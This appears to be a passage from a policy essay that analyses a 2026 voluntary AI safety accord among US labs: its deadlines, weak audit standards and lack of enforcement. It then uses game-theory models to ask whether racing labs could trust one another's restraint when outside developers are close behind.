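An assurance device gives each lab more reason to expect restraint from the others, or makes racing less profitable. To do either, it must specify what the labs must refrain from doing. The accord asks for internal controls on models during training and deployment, a company team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. It sets no limit on how fast a company may develop, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises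 its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. He had rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each lab can be careful on its own, which helps to explain why the accord takes the same view. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and the signatories commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them. None of these commitments depends on what the other signatories do, which is how labs would write an agreement if they thought these precautions were worth taking alone.

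Signing also required little new action. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The accord could still be useful if it turned vague promises into commitments rivals could check, and in December the companies agreed on dates for doing that. The next table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and adds what a rival could learn from each item.

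| Deadline | Commitment | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Whether the company announces one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
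| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee review | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

According to the White House wording quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim" to hold the board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so by the end of January a company could have met every deadline without anyone outside it knowing whether its controls work.

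Another problem, raised by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore satisfy the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The objection is right, even though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would profit from stricter rules.

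How much a favourable audit should raise a lab's trust in its rival depends on how strict the auditor is. Suppose a lab is 50% sure that its rival is careful. A strict auditor might pass 95% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones, so a favourable report would raise the lab's confidence to 90%. A lenient auditor might pass 95% of careful labs and 70% of careless ones. Its favourable report would raise confidence to only 58%, below the 67% a lab needs to cooperate when the payoffs are 10, 8, 5 and 1. Each company chooses its own auditor, and a careless company has the strongest reason to choose a lenient one, so rivals should discount a favourable report unless they know the auditor's methods.

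Labs that want to slow down together need to know whether their rivals are slowing down, which even a perfect audit of safety practices would not show. The audit could establish that a rival monitors its models for deception, but the rival might still be training its next model as fast as its computers allow.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps awkward questions from the administration's AI task force, which arranged the December dates. It might also face a claim that it had misled customers. These consequences may be enough to make a company name an auditor, since that takes little effort, but they are unlikely to outweigh the gain from being first with a much stronger model.

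Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the harm (quoted in Duball and in Rugaber et al.). The accord barely changes the payoff from racing, though it says that codifying its steps "may make sense" later. The Center for AI Safety also hoped in 2023 that voluntary commitments would lead to something binding, but three years later the new commitments are still voluntary.

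The accord may do more good through a less prominent clause, in which its signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards. Regular meetings let each company announce a plan to all its main rivals at once. Competition law will limit what the companies can agree to there, but they could compare what their auditors are allowed to see.

### What restraint is worth when others are close behind

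Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. No Chinese developer signed either. The US and Chinese governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents a week earlier, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A leader who thinks this way would rather both sides race than both hold back, as in the game called deadlock, so trusting China more would not change his mind.

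How much the absent labs matter depends on how far behind they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

If the signatories stopped and the outsiders kept their present speed, a three-month lead would last three months. If the signatories only slowed to a fraction g of the outsiders' speed, the lead would last longer, because the gap would close by only 1 − g months of progress each month. A lead of L months would then last L/(1 − g) months.

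| Signatories' speed relative to outsiders' | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 30 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 60 months |

A modest slowdown among the signatories could therefore last more than a year before anybody overtook them, but a long pause could not. The estimates may be too pessimistic. Raschka compares public models, and the leading labs have stronger ones they haven't released. Outsiders also learn from the leaders' products, so they might slow down when the leaders do. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them or make users keep the safeguards.

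The lag also limits what a lab can achieve by withholding a release. If the gap was similar in the spring, an open model could have matched Mythos Preview by about July, unless the open developers were further behind in hacking than in other skills. Software companies would have had about three months, which is useful for fixing known flaws but far too short for most safety research. A lab that withheld a model for longer might also have to compete with a free equivalent when it started selling the model.

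Outsiders raise the trust that signatories need in one another as well. In the RAND model, the required belief is h/c, the head-start gain divided by the shared disaster cost. Suppose there is a probability k that outsiders will cause the disaster whatever the signatories do. Joint restraint then avoids an expected loss of only (1 − k)c, and the required belief becomes:

b* = h / [(1 − k)c]

With h at 2 and c at 10, a signatory needs 20% confidence in its rival if outsiders pose no threat, 40% if k is 50%, and 80% if k is 75%. If k is above 80%, the signatories are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, even though the danger is as great as before. For a delay of a few weeks, k is probably close to zero. For a year-long pause with outsiders three months behind, k could be high, at least if those outsiders have enough computing power to keep going alone.

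### Closely spaced releases, hurried tests and missed dates

Much of what labs have done looks like racing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within a single month and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for the next month. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 in November, while Dario Amodei was calling for slower progress. Frequent releases leave less time to test each model and pressure rivals to respond. They don't prove that research is speeding up, since a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps.

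The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Duball, citing *The New York Times*, writes that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks, and that the company ignored staff concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. This fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where labs trade safety for speed, but it could also be mismanagement. The breach led to a lawsuit and a public outcry, so better tests might have served OpenAI's own interests whatever its rivals did.

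Labs have missed commitments too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and other companies promised to publish policies on severe risks by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said it would release a revised version within three months, but *TechCrunch* reported in May that xAI had missed that deadline.

The other labs' response is a small test of the repeated game. Labs playing grim trigger would have abandoned their own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all kept theirs, though later versions let them respond to less careful rivals. They may have been forgiving, or they may have considered xAI too weak to matter at the time. Their policies may also have restricted them so little that they had nothing to gain by dropping them.

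No lab has yet made a large sacrifice alongside a rival whose restraint was verified, so none of the cases so far can establish that the labs are in a stag hunt. The cases don't establish a prisoner's dilemma either, because no lab has yet had the chance to exploit rivals that had demonstrably slowed their research.

| Case | Models it fits | Explanation that needs no trust | What it cannot decide |
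|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, then releases Fable 5 | A leader that gains by being careful alone; an opening move in a repeated game | Liability, publicity, a lead large enough to wait | Whether Anthropic would slow its research, or would have waited with a rival level |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, then releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Holding back alone is better for this product | A faulty model, lawsuits, other new models on sale | Whether OpenAI would delay a model that was safe to sell but dangerous to race towards |
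| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | Stag hunt; repeated prisoner's dilemma with small stakes | Free outside testing, reputation | Whether either trusts the other about unreleased models |
| Labs share warnings | All, if sharing pays for itself | Common enemies such as criminals | Whether labs share warnings that reveal a lead |
| Six companies sign the accord | All, because it doesn't limit pace | Cheap promises, pressure from the White House, fear of regulation | Whether signatories would hold back if others did |
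| Close releases and hurried tests | Prisoner's dilemma; stag hunt with too little trust; deadlock; punishment in a repeated game | Ordinary competition, poor management | Whether labs would stop if they expected rivals to stop |
| xAI misses its date and rivals keep their policies | Forgiving play in a repeated game; precautions worth taking alone | Policies that cost little to keep | Whether labs would retaliate after a serious breach |
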